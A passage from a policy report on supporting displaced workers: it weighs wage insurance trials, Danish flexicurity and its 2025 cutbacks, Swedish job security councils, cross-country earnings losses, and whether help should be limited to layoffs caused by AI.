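In Canada, the offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But fifteen months after the offer, the people who received it were earning 4.6 percent less on average than the control group. Both groups had drawn about the same amount in unemployment benefits, so the government recovered almost nothing, and the trial cost it C$1,340 per person offered the supplement. Voyer thought some people had taken lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have, which is the harm the search model allows for.

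Six in ten of the Canadian workers offered the supplement did not find a full-time job within the 26 weeks, and only two in ten ever received a payment. Those who did got C$8,705 on average. In *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers*, Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) concluded that the main barrier was finding suitable full-time work in time. Workers in focus groups said the supplement didn't make them search harder or sooner, but did lead them to consider entry-level jobs and other fields.

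German take-up was also low, at fewer than 10,000 people by 2006. In October 2011, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan mailed a brochure about the scheme to 2,600 randomly chosen unemployed men and compared them with about 20,000 others, to test whether take-up was low because people didn't know about it. Their paper, *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (2016), found that the brochure raised the share who knew of the scheme by about 20 percentage points and, among men under 60, the share who claimed by 2 to 3 points.

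The brochure's effect on finding work depended on age. Men aged 50 to 54 who got it were 5 percentage points less likely to have found a job by the end of the year, perhaps because they had become choosier, and they later earned less. Men aged 55 to 59 were 4 points more likely to have found one by the end of 2012, and men over 60 did not respond. Van den Berg and colleagues interpret the result for the youngest group as a windfall for people who would have worked anyway, and the result for men aged 55 to 59 as a real gain. But that gain is hard to credit to the subsidy, because it appeared only after the end of 2011, when the scheme had closed to new claims.

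The German trial tested a brochure during a scheme's last three months, and about two-thirds of the men knew about the scheme without the brochure, so the trial provides little evidence about wage insurance itself. The Canadian trial is much better evidence. Hyman and colleagues attribute its modest results to a small sample and the 26-week deadline. The sample size is an unconvincing explanation because the experiment had 8,144 people. It also assigned them at random, which is a stronger design than comparing people on either side of a birthday.

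The deadline for finding a job explains more. In the US data, over 40 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so a 26-week deadline like Canada's would have excluded them. The American scheme had such a deadline in its pilot phase before 2009, and very few people claimed. But a subsidy with a deadline can still work. Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave lone parents on welfare a year to find full-time work, and according to Hyman and colleagues, it raised employment and paid for itself.

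A deadline that shuts people out doesn't explain why average earnings fell, either. The higher subsidy rate may partly explain it. At 75 percent, the 52-year-old would gain only $50 a week by holding out for a $900 job instead of a $700 one, compared with $100 under the US rules. A worker who also faced a deadline would have good reason to take the first full-time job offered. If this explanation is right, a new scheme should probably copy the American rate and avoid the Canadian deadline, and its designers should expect an effect smaller than $18,260.

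### Objections to a wider scheme

The American estimate applies to workers displaced at about age 50, while the average displaced worker is about 40. Hyman and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race, education or local unemployment, but they could not test other ages. Nothing in the search model depends on age, and a 35-year-old has more working years to benefit from a start in a new industry. But Card, Kluve and Weber's evidence suggests that a 35-year-old also gains more from training, so wage insurance might lead them to take a quick job and skip a course that would have paid better. The program's designers limited it to older workers because they thought retraining was less worthwhile for them. The state trials of wage top-ups that Raise Us plans to fund could include younger workers to test whether the estimate holds for them.

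Scale is a harder problem. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims qualified for the US scheme, too few to affect anybody else's chances of a job, but in a national scheme some of the work insured people gained would come at the expense of other jobseekers. By the same arithmetic as before, the government would still break even if about 70 percent of the gain were lost in this way. Nobody has measured how much would be lost, though the share would presumably be higher in a slump, when more people compete for each vacancy.

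Another complaint is that the scheme gives people different incomes for the same work. The 52-year-old on $700 a week takes home $850, while a colleague who has always earned $700 gets nothing extra. Someone who fell from $1,500 to $700 would take home $1,100. But the employer pays all three the same, and unemployment insurance also gives more to people who earned more. The $10,000 cap narrows the difference, because the person who fell from $1,500 would reach it in 25 weeks and would receive no more from the scheme in total than the 52-year-old.

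The complaint is stronger for people whose old jobs paid badly. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that these workers' next jobs can hardly pay much less, because minimum wages and collective agreements set a floor. Wage insurance therefore offers them almost nothing, even though they have the least savings to live on while they look for work.

Critics can also call wage insurance a subsidy to low-wage employers. If a million people will accept $700 because a fund adds $150, firms that used to offer $750 may be able to offer less. In the US scheme, eligible workers' starting pay did not fall measurably, but employers had no part in the payments and did not know which applicants were eligible. This is less reassuring for a national scheme, where any employer could assume that most applicants who had lost a job were insured. Germany addressed this by requiring jobs to pay the collectively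 agreed wage or, where there was no agreement, at least the customary local rate. The rule protected wages, but earlier German research, which Hyman and colleagues cite, found that workers had trouble getting approval for jobs outside collective agreements.

Finally, much of the money goes to people who would have taken the same job anyway. In Canada two in ten people received the supplement, but the offer moved only 4.4 in a hundred into full-time work sooner, so roughly four out of five recipients would have returned to work just as soon without it. Voyer argues that the scheme's success depends on its purpose. It gave the Canadian government little for its money as a way to speed up the return to work, but it could succeed as compensation for people who bear an unusually large share of the costs of economic change. If the purpose is compensation, the scheme should pay the 52-year-old who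 would have taken the $700 job anyway.

### What a general scheme would cost

Economists at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have proposed wage insurance since 1984, and Robert Litan has advocated it since 1986. In 2005 Litan, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren proposed covering all permanently displaced full-time workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs. Their plan, set out in Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, would have paid half of lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. They estimated that it would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 for each worker in the country.

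AI has revived interest in wage insurance. In autumn 2026, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposed a costed strategy to protect workers from AI-driven disruption. Horwitz and Moller want federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. In Canada, the Mowat Centre, a policy institute at the University of Toronto, called wage insurance the most promising way to insure against large losses, because most of the loss comes after people return to work. Public Policy Forum's *Reforming Canada's Income Support Framework* also favours a top-up paid to the worker.

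The cost per claimant depends mostly on the cap.

| Design | Payment per claimant, over up to two years | Cost per million claimants |
|---|---|---|
| US scheme, average payment | $5,600 | $5.6 billion |
| US scheme, everyone at the cap | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| 2005 Brookings plan, everyone at the cap | $20,000 | $20 billion |

These costs don't subtract any savings on benefits or extra tax revenue. Under the US scheme, 85 percent of claimants never reached the cap. The 52-year-old, with a gap of $15,600 a year, would collect $10,000 under the old US rules and $15,600 under the 2005 plan.

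According to the 2026 displacement survey, about 1.1 million people a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent were working again, and about half of those who moved between full-time jobs earned less than before. If everyone who earned less claimed wage insurance, there would be roughly 370,000 new claimants a year, costing about $2.1 billion. The cost would be higher if the scheme covered workers with shorter service, or in a year when heavy layoffs were followed by quick rehiring at lower pay.

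The timing of the offer matters too. A scheme that offers the subsidy on the first day of unemployment can prevent long spells out of work, but it pays many people who would have found a job within weeks. It may also lead some people to claim unemployment benefits when they otherwise wouldn't have. A scheme that waits six months reaches those who need it most, but by then, as Voyer notes, employers may no longer want them or may offer them much less.

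When a government adopts wage insurance to save money, the savings may go to a different budget from the one that pays for it. In the United States, states pay ordinary unemployment benefits from their own funds, so the federal government would pay for a federal scheme while the states kept part of the savings. Only people with new jobs can claim wage insurance, so spending on it would tend to fall when jobs are scarcest, leaving unemployment insurance to cover most of the loss.

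## How do Denmark and Sweden share the cost of job loss?

Danish employers can lay off staff about as easily as American ones, but Danish taxpayers and insurance funds cover much more of the loss. An unemployed Dane can draw benefits for up to two years and in return must look for work, meet a caseworker, and take part in training or work placements. Economists call this combination flexicurity. In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run organisations that help laid-off workers, and since 2022 the government has also paid mid-career workers to study. Five years after a mass layoff, workers in both countries earn about 11 percent less than similar workers who were not laid off. In Italy, Spain and Portugal the loss is 24 to 33 percent.

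French workers lose only about 12 percent even though France does not have the Danish model, so it is hard to say how much of the Scandinavian result comes from flexicurity.

### What happens to a Dane who loses a job

Danish employers' freedom to dismiss staff dates from the September Agreement of 1899, which ended a dispute of more than 100 days. At one point, employers had locked out over half of all organised workers. As Kreiner and Svarer explain in *Danish Flexicurity* (2022), employers accepted the workers' right to organise, and unions accepted the employers' right to manage, including hiring and firing. Unions and employers still negotiate pay, and Denmark has no legal minimum wage.

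Dismissing a worker costs a Danish firm little. In the mid-2010s, if the worker had been employed there for at least three months, the employer paid for the first three days of unemployment and the insurance fund paid after that. Workers choose whether to join a fund. The government pays a large part of the cost of the insurance, which encourages people in safe jobs to stay insured and limits adverse selection.

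For a single worker without children who earned two-thirds of the average wage, benefits after three months of unemployment replace 83 percent of take-home pay in Denmark and 57 percent in the United States. If the worker took home $600 a week, that is $498 in Denmark and $342 in the United States. By the third year, both workers have used up their unemployment insurance. The Dane can then get up to $402 a week in means-tested support, while the American gets $48, mostly in food aid. The gap is smaller for families with children, and for better-paid workers because Danish benefits have a ceiling.

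| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longest normal period of unemployment insurance | 24 months | 6 months |
| Take-home pay replaced after three months, low-paid single worker | 83% | 57% |
| Take-home pay replaced in the third year, same worker | 67% | 8% |
| Public spending on active labour market programmes, share of GDP | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Public spending on unemployment benefits and similar payments, share of GDP | 1.1% | 0.2% |
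| Taxes, share of GDP | 46% | 24% |
| Workers who belong to a union | 66% | 10% |

Under the rules Kreiner and Svarer describe, which Denmark has since loosened, a newly unemployed person met a caseworker within the first month and regularly after that. The caseworker checked the person's job applications, gave advice, and could send them on a short job-search course. If that was not enough, the next step was a four-week placement with an employer or a short course linked to local jobs. After about six months, the person could move into a subsidised job for up to four months or start a longer education programme. Anyone who refused to take part could lose benefits, and about 12 percent of unemployed people received a sanction at some point in 2021.

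Education is free, and Denmark is the only OECD country where the public sector both provides and pays for off-the-job vocational courses for employed people. A Dane who wants to retrain before a layoff therefore doesn't face Becker's question of whether the worker or the firm should pay the fee.

### Why generous benefits alone failed

Denmark had easy dismissal and generous benefits long before it had low unemployment. Benefits officially lasted two and a half years, but people could qualify for another two and a half by joining a programme just before their benefits ran out, so in practice support hardly ever ended. Participation was voluntary, and programmes were much less intensive than they later became.

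Danish unemployment reached 10 percent in the early 1980s. It fell only to 8 percent in 1986 and 1987 as the economy recovered, while hourly pay in industry rose by 7 percent a year, or 4 percent after inflation. Unemployment then climbed to 14 percent in 1993, and it averaged more than 10 percent from 1980 to 1994. A survey in the early 1990s found that 40 percent of people on unemployment insurance were either not looking for a job or not ready to take one.

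Denmark changed its rules in 1994 to require claimants to apply for jobs, accept suitable offers and join programmes, or face sanctions. Danes call this principle "ret og pligt", rights and duties, because the state also has a duty to help. One in six unemployed people took part in a programme during the year before the reform, compared with more than half in the 2010s. The government also cut the maximum period of benefits to four years around 2000 and later to two. Unemployment fell for most of the 15 years after the 1994 reform and averaged 4.4 percent from 2006 to 2020.

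Compulsory programmes can help even if people learn nothing in them, because they discourage claims from those who don't want a job. Suppose basic social assistance pays s a week, unemployment insurance pays a higher amount b, and claimants of b must spend h hours a week in a programme. If a person values an hour of free time at v, claiming b is worthwhile only when

b − v × h > s, or v < (b − s) / h

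Let s be $300, b $500 and h 20 hours, so that the dividing line is $10 an hour. A jobseeker who values free time at $4 an hour gives up $80 worth of it to gain $200. Someone who would rather not work, and values free time at $12 an hour, would give up $240 worth and so stays on basic assistance. The government can then afford a high benefit for the jobseeker. This is a simplified version of a model that Kreiner helped to develop. Its weakness is that a parent of small children or a person in pain may also value an hour at $12 but still want a job, and the rule would drive them away from the higher benefit.

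Compulsion also affects people who do want work. Some search harder or accept a lower wage to avoid a programme (the threat effect). Others may learn something useful in it. But people usually look for jobs less while attending (the lock-in effect), and this can cancel out the gains.

Kreiner and Svarer attribute the fall in unemployment mainly to the compulsory programmes. Both have co-chaired the Danish Economic Councils, which advise the government, so they are well placed to judge but are not outsiders. Denmark also shortened benefits in the same period, and wage bargaining moved from whole sectors towards individual firms during the 1990s. Kreiner and Svarer think the change in bargaining was too small to explain such a large fall. Nobody can separate the effects of shorter benefits and compulsory programmes by looking at one country's unemployment rate, so experiments give better evidence.

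### What the Danish trials found

The Danish government has run eleven randomised trials of employment programmes since 2005. In the first, Quickly Back to Work, two counties split newly unemployed people on insurance benefits by birthday in the winter of 2005–2006. Those born on the 1st to the 15th of a month had to attend job-search courses early and meet a caseworker often. If they were still unemployed after 18 weeks, they had to spend at least three months in a full-time programme. Those born later in the month got the usual service.

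After ten weeks, about half of the first group were still unemployed, compared with about 60 percent of the second. By around week 20, the number still unemployed was 30 percent lower than it would have been under the usual service. The Danish Economic Councils calculated that the government's net gain was about 15,000 kroner ($2,500) for each person in the trial, mostly from savings on benefits.

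Much of the effect came from the threat of having to attend a compulsory programme. Several research teams found that people left unemployment faster as the start date approached. A randomised study of the American unemployment insurance system by Dan Black and three colleagues found a similar response.

A second trial, in 2008, tested the parts separately. It compared frequent individual meetings, cheaper group meetings, and programmes that began after 13 weeks instead of 26. All three increased weeks in work and saved the government money. Individual meetings saved the most and early programmes the least. The results of Mathematica's American trial also favoured counselling over funded training.

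Both groups in these trials lived under the Danish system, so the results show the effect of doing more of it, or doing it sooner, but not what would happen without it. Kreiner and Svarer summarise effects on employment and public finances, so a person who left benefits early for a worse job counts as a success. Participants may also have taken jobs that other people would have got. Pieter Gautier and colleagues, who also studied Quickly Back to Work, found that unemployed people in the same counties who were not in the programme took longer to find work once it began. The $2,500 figure does not account for their losses.

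Later trials involved people with weaker ties to work, such as those on long-term social assistance or sickness benefits, and young people with mental health problems. The results were worse, and often gave no solid reason to use the programmes. These results matter for older displaced workers, who can end up in one of these groups if they don't find work. Andersen (*A flexicurity labor market during recession*, 2015) similarly reports that programmes that start late have little or no effect. Denmark has moved money from classroom courses to cheaper on-the-job training, partly because long courses keep people from searching for work.

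### How the system handled a recession and robots

The 2008 financial crisis tested the model severely. Danish output fell by at least 5 percent in a year, and unemployment rose by 4 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, almost double the average rise in OECD countries. Danish and American firms adjusted mostly by cutting staff, while French firms made almost half of their adjustment by cutting hours.

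Long-term unemployment stayed fairly low. By 2013, people were moving from unemployment into jobs about as fast as before the pre-crisis boom, and close to 40 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for less than three months. Andersen describes this as a kind of work-sharing, because many people were unemployed briefly instead of a few for years. Denmark also had money to spend on the system. Its public budget responds more strongly to economic conditions than any other in the OECD, so Andersen argues that governments have to save in good years to sustain the model in bad ones.

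Easy dismissal also gives workers and firms less reason to invest in skills that only one firm can use. Firms can lay people off during a quiet month and leave the insurance fund to support them, since the employer's payment may be far below the cost to society.

Flexicurity has not protected everybody from new technology or trade either. Anders Humlum found that industrial robots in Denmark raised average real wages but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing. Robots account for about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990. Other researchers found that moving production abroad cut low-skilled workers' jobs and wages, and that competition from China raised workers' risk of unemployment. Kreiner and Svarer conclude from Denmark's low overall unemployment that the system helps people move to other work. This is plausible, but overall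 unemployment can be low even when the people who had to move suffered large losses.

### Why Denmark is now cutting back

In April 2025, seven Danish parties agreed to cut the programmes that Kreiner and Svarer credit with the country's success. The deal will save the government 2.7 billion kroner a year in the long run, according to the employment ministry's text of it, *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, 2025). HK Kommunal, the union for municipal office staff, says this is about 22 to 23 percent of the budget.

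The parties had a reasonable complaint. Danes were attending more than 2.4 million meetings a year, and caseworkers spent as much time documenting them as talking to people. About half of all spending on the programmes went to running the job centres.

The ministry's factsheet *Ti centrale initiativer* (2025) says that people on unemployment insurance will have four compulsory meetings in the first six months instead of six. Sanctions for people with problems other than unemployment should fall by 90%, which partly answers the objection that compulsion hits those who find it hardest to comply.

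*IT-Nyhedsbrev til jobcentre & a-kasser* (2026), from the state employment agency STAR, explains the meeting rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. The insurance fund sees every new claimant once in person and can then excuse up to 25 percent of them from further meetings if it thinks they will find work by themselves. Municipalities take over after three months. They can excuse up to 25 percent of the unemployed people close to the labour market from meetings, and up to 25 percent from the programmes that otherwise become compulsory after six months at the latest. STAR's *IT-nyhedsbrev 2026 3* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected date for a new main law on employment programmes.

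The trials support frequent early meetings, but the reform cuts them. The ministry expects this to do little harm. It estimates that the whole reform will permanently reduce employment by the equivalent of 550 full-time workers, a saving of nearly 5 million kroner a year for each job lost. That ratio makes the cuts to meetings look better than they are, because most of the savings come from elsewhere, including benefit schemes for people who are ill and cuts of 540 million kroner to guidance and short courses. Still, excusing people who would find a job anyway is sensible if caseworkers can identify them. Hanushek and colleagues found that losses are hard to predict, so caseworkers will probably get some of these decisions wrong. Excused claimants also no longer face the threat of a programme, and the trials suggest that this threat got many people back to work.

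The Danish government abolished the job rotation scheme, under which unemployed people filled in for employees away on courses, but it widened the list of vocational programmes that some unemployed people can take while receiving 110 percent of their normal benefit. Municipalities may make deeper cuts. Aarhus Kommune, which runs Denmark's second-largest city, planned to cut programmes for people on unemployment insurance by 14 percent in 2026 and 30 percent by 2030. The metalworkers' union Dansk Metal, in a statement reposted by DK Havenergi, warned that the help people receive will depend on where they live and that more people will have to manage on their own.

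Denmark's new centre-left government took office in June 2026. Its programme, Statsministeriet's *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, proposes talks with unions and employers on a career-change fund. The fund would help people retrain, including those who have worked for many years and those whose skills AI is likely to make less useful. Simonsen (2026) notes in *Denmark's New Government* that the government has not yet explained how it will pay for several of its plans.

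Another proposal would move some of the cost to workers. The pension company AP Pension wants politicians to let unemployed people draw on their pension savings, partly to pay for education. Iversen (2026) reported in *Nyt pensionsforslag* that several companies and one union found the idea interesting. The finance workers' union warned that knowledge workers could lose out unless the country better plans how to fund career changes. A 52-year-old who spent savings on a course would have about 15 years to replace them, and would bear the whole loss if the course did not lead to a job.

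### What Swedish employers pay for

Swedish law protects workers against dismissal more strongly than Danish law does, and job security councils provide much of the help after a layoff. Unions and employers set up TRR, the best-known council, in 1974 for white-collar staff in private firms, and TSL in 2004 for manual workers. Employers covered by the collective agreements pay a small share of their payroll every year, whether or not they are laying anyone off. For a long time the rate was about 0.3 percent.

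When a member firm makes people redundant, the council gives each of them an adviser, often before the job has ended. It can pay for short courses, and TRR also tops up some older staff's unemployment benefits. Workers don't have to show why their job disappeared. Unlike severance pay, the help doesn't depend on whether the old employer has any money left, because all member firms have already paid into the council.

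A contribution of 0.3 percent on a salary of $52,000 is $156 a year. If 2 in every 100 workers lose their jobs in a year, the contributions come to $7,800 for each worker who does. That would pay for good advice and a short course, but it is about a sixth of the $49,400 that the 52-year-old loses in two years. The councils therefore cover much more of the cost of finding a new job than of the lost pay, which the worker and the unemployment insurance system bear.

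Most people who use a council find work again, but that doesn't show that the councils help. Bertheau and colleagues found that about 80 percent of Swedish workers displaced in 2010 had a job by the following year, and the figure was about the same in Denmark and France, which have no such councils. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to compare workers who received it with workers in similar layoffs who did not.

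The study grant came out of a 2022 bargain in which unions accepted looser dismissal rules. It covers 80 percent of previous pay, up to a ceiling, for as much as 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the last 14 years and can apply while still employed. Workers outside the collective agreements can now get advice from a public version of the councils.

At 80 percent of $1,000 a week, the 52-year-old would receive $35,200 over 44 weeks, close to the $36,400 in wages they would lose during a year of study. The grant's ceiling is below that salary, so the worker would actually get less, though the councils can top up the grant for people whose employers belong to them. At first, the student finance agency received more applications than it could handle, and many applicants waited months for a decision. People choose to apply, and many of them are in secure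 work, so neither demand for the grant nor applicants' later pay would show how much it helps someone who has just lost a job.

### Comparing losses across seven countries

Separate national studies can be misleading about which country treats displaced workers best, because they define layoffs differently and compare displaced workers with different groups. Estimates of the loss in France range from 16 to 36 percent, and comparing two well-known studies would make Italian workers look better off than Danish ones.

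Bertheau and colleagues used the same method on official records from seven countries, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. They followed workers aged 50 or under who had been with their employer for at least three years and lost their job when a workplace of 50 or more people shrank by at least 30 percent. They matched each one to a worker of the same sex in the same industry, with similar pay, age and length of service, who did not lose a job in a mass layoff. The table shows losses relative to these matched workers.

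| | Earnings after 1 year | Earnings after 5 years | Chance of having any work after 5 years | Daily wage of those in work after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points | −4% |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points | −8% |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points | −7% |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points | −12% |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points | −5% |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points | −7% |
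| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points | −17% |

The countries differ mainly in whether displaced workers find work again. Portuguese workers who found jobs lost little in daily pay, but between 15 and 25 percent of those displaced in Portugal, Spain and Italy had not returned to work five years later. Women were more likely than men to leave the workforce permanently, especially in the south. Differences in the workers' age, pay and industry explain little of the gap between countries.

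Danish and Swedish workers who find new jobs still lose some pay by moving to firms that pay everybody less. After five years, these moves account for 44 percent of the wage loss in Denmark and 51 percent in Sweden, well above the 17 percent that Lachowska and colleagues found in Washington State.

Comparing these figures with the American ones requires care. Bertheau and colleagues show that comparing displaced workers only with people who kept the same job throughout, as Jacobson and colleagues did, can double the measured loss. The European figures also leave out benefits. Including them would probably widen the lead of Denmark and Sweden, which have generous welfare states, though Bertheau and colleagues call this speculative.

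The 2022 draft of their paper attributed part of the difference between countries to active labour market programmes. The abstract of the 2023 published version does not mention these programmes, and the article refers readers to the draft for the analysis of institutions. The published comparison therefore measures the gap without testing any explanation for it. Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of one policy from the effects of other things Denmark and Sweden share, such as strong unions and high employment among women.

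Workers who lose their jobs in Denmark and Sweden have nearly identical earnings losses, even though the two countries have quite different dismissal rules, so easy firing is unlikely to explain why the losses are small. Narrow pay differences are a likelier explanation. Only 8 percent of full-time employees in Denmark earn less than two-thirds of the median wage, compared with 24 percent in the United States, so the pay of a Dane who finds new full-time work usually can't fall very far.

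In an average year, 2.8 percent of the Danish workers in the study lost their jobs in mass layoffs, compared with 1.3 percent of the Swedes and 0.7 percent of the French. The loss after a layoff is about the same in Denmark and France, but Danish workers face it four times as often. They accept this because benefits are generous and new jobs are usually easy to find.

### What other countries could copy

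Kreiner and Svarer doubt that the United States could adopt the whole system. Spending 2 percent of GDP on active programmes would cost about $440 billion a year, before any increase in benefits. But Denmark's 2 percent also covers many people who were never displaced, including those on sickness benefits and long-term social assistance. Raising American spending from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP would cost roughly $22 billion a year. If all of it went to the roughly 2.5 million people displaced in an average year, it would provide about $8,800 of help per person.

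Early meetings would be the easiest part of the Danish system for the United States to adopt. They cost little, had the best results in the 2008 trial, and can take place while someone is still drawing an ordinary American benefit. The later stages would be harder, because Danish programmes become compulsory at about six months, when most American benefits stop. An agency can't require attendance as a condition of a payment it has already ended, so a country with benefits this short would have to extend them before adopting the Danish duties.

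Duties to accept a job are also harsher where unions are weak. A Danish claimant who must accept a suitable job will usually get a union-negotiated wage, because collective agreements cover 84 percent of workers in Denmark, compared with 12 percent in the United States. Pressure on Americans to take the first offer could push them into much lower pay, as the Canadian earnings supplement may have done to its recipients.

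High wage floors also keep some people out of work. When Danes turn 18 and the adult minimum applies, their hourly pay rises by 40 percent and a third of those with jobs lose them. Kreiner and Svarer also suggest that the floors help explain why the employment gap between immigrants and people born in Denmark is close to 30 percentage points, while the equivalent gap in the United States is less than 20. Denmark needs its training programmes partly because people whose work is worth less than the minimum can't get a job without them.

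Kreiner and Svarer also point to Denmark's small and fairly uniform population. Size is a weak objection to copying the Danish system in the United States, since American states already run unemployment insurance and several have about as many people as Denmark. Trust is a stronger objection, because in the international figures they use, 63 percent of Danes have confidence in their government, compared with 31 percent of Americans, and Danes are less inclined to think that claiming benefits they are not entitled to can be justified. Caseworkers have a lot of discretion over who must attend a programme, and people who distrust the agency may see their decisions as arbitrary. But Danes had good reason to lose confidence in their own system by 1993, when unemployment was 14 percent and many claimants were not looking for work, and they repaired it.

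Sweden's councils cost much less, but they depend on collective agreements that few American firms have. A state could require every employer to pay a similar contribution, as states already do for unemployment insurance. That would raise the money, but it wouldn't supply the unions and employers who run the Swedish councils and know which firms are hiring.

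## Should help depend on AI having caused the layoff?

Swedish job security councils and Danish insurance funds help people whatever the reason for the layoff. The United States has sometimes been more selective. Besides Trade Adjustment Assistance, Leibenluft mentions help for people who lost work in the farm crisis of the Great Depression and, since the 1990s, for coal miners and loggers affected by environmental rules. Such help is cause-tested, meaning that workers get it only if they can show that a particular force caused their job loss.

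Some American politicians and writers now want special help for people who lose their jobs to AI, while others would improve unemployment insurance for everyone. Limiting help to people laid off because of AI would cost less, but the limit would be very hard to apply fairly. Often only the employer knows why it cut a job, and it may have reasons not to say.

### Why AI is hard to single out

Suppose an insurance company employs 120 clerks, who each process 50 claims a day. In one year it loses a fifth of its business and installs AI software that lets each clerk process 60 claims. It now needs 80 clerks, so it lays off 40. The software alone would have cut the number needed to 100, and the lost business alone to 96. An official who counts the software first will attribute 20 of the layoffs to AI, and one who counts the lost business first will attribute 16. Neither method identifies which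 of the 40 clerks lost their jobs to AI.

If the government paid only clerks who would have kept their jobs without AI, it would have to choose 16 of the 40 arbitrarily. Trade cases used a looser rule, that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. A similar rule for AI would cover all 40 clerks, including the 24 who would have lost their jobs anyway. Investigators in trade cases could also consult import statistics, but no public record shows which firms use AI or for what. If the insurer had lost its business to a rival that used AI to cut prices, AI would have caused all the layoffs, even if the insurer had never used it.

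Many firms shrink without laying anyone off. The insurer could get down to 80 clerks by not replacing people who leave. That fits the payroll records, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found weaker hiring but no rise in separations. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect fewer layoffs when demand for a skill falls gradually, because some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields. AI could then remove a third of the clerks' jobs without any layoff for an official to examine.

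Employers also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role and reasons to hide it. A company that blames AI can present job cuts to investors as progress instead of admitting that sales are weak. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (July 2026) notes that employers point to AI whether or not the evidence supports the claim. But a WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* said that a company may damage its reputation by admitting it replaced people with software. WIRED added that firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which makes it hard for economists to trace layoffs to it.

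A benefit for workers laid off because of AI would give employers another reason to misreport why they cut jobs. If taxpayers funded it, employers could help departing staff at no cost to themselves by blaming AI. If a levy on firms that automate funded it, those firms would have a strong reason to blame something else.

### What happened when New York asked

Large employers in New York must warn the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025, they have also had to tick a box on the notice if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and name the technology. In just over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to the National Law Review (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven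 layoffs* (2026).

Companies have been more willing to cite AI in public. US employers attributed 54,694 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures cited in Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. These figures and New York's notices don't cover the same layoffs. A company can announce cuts planned for years ahead in any state, while New York requires a notice only when a large layoff is close, and firms that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled don't file one. Still, the state asked only whether technology had contributed, and it is hard to believe that technology contributed to none of the layoffs at 160 companies.

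Other states have copied the idea anyway. Giella counted three with disclosure rules by December 2026. California's governor signed a law on September 30 that requires extra information when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law leaves the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would require large companies to report AI-related job losses.

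New York's legislature has also tried to collect better information. In June 2026 both houses passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors and union leaders were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

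Annual reports would be more useful than a box on a layoff notice because they would cover hiring. But information that is accurate enough for statistics may not be accurate enough to decide who gets a benefit. Researchers can compare many firms and allow for some false answers, but a single false answer could cost the 52-year-old months of income.

### Reasons to target AI layoffs

The simplest reason to limit help to AI layoffs is cost. Suppose Congress offered 26 more weeks of benefits at $500 a week, or $13,000 per person. Covering the 142,393 people in the Challenger count would cost at most $1.9 billion. Covering all of the roughly 2.5 million Americans displaced in an average year would cost up to $32.5 billion, though many would find work before using any of the money. The AI-only version would save money by excluding people who may have lost just as much for other reasons.

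Another reason is that some companies profit from the change. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax large technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund". In an endorsement published by Kelly's office (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton said the bill recognised that companies profiting from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a compulsory insurance fund that would collect more from firms that use more AI. Benefits would depend on workers' earlier pay, their chances of finding work and how much retraining they needed. The article concedes that the charge could discourage AI adoption, especially by small businesses.

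Even if AI companies owe something, the money doesn't have to go only to people who can prove that AI caused their layoffs. Senator Ron Wyden's proposals, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would tax data-centre operators to fund worker assistance and also improve unemployment insurance for everyone. States already charge employers higher unemployment insurance taxes after layoffs, up to a cap. Raising the cap would make a firm that replaced 40 clerks with software pay more, without anyone having to prove that the software caused the layoffs. The drawback is that firms have a reason to dispute former employees' benefit claims, because those claims raise their taxes.

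People also lose more when their whole occupation is shrinking and they have to leave it, as many of Pennsylvania's factory workers did. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when telephone companies automated their switchboards, existing operators suffered, but later generations of young women found other work. Equitable Growth expects similar losses if AI makes people with the same skills redundant at the same time, because they will compete for the same vacancies. These losses justify more help for people in declining occupations, but they would be just as large if the cause were imports or a change in customers' tastes.

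### Fairness and speed

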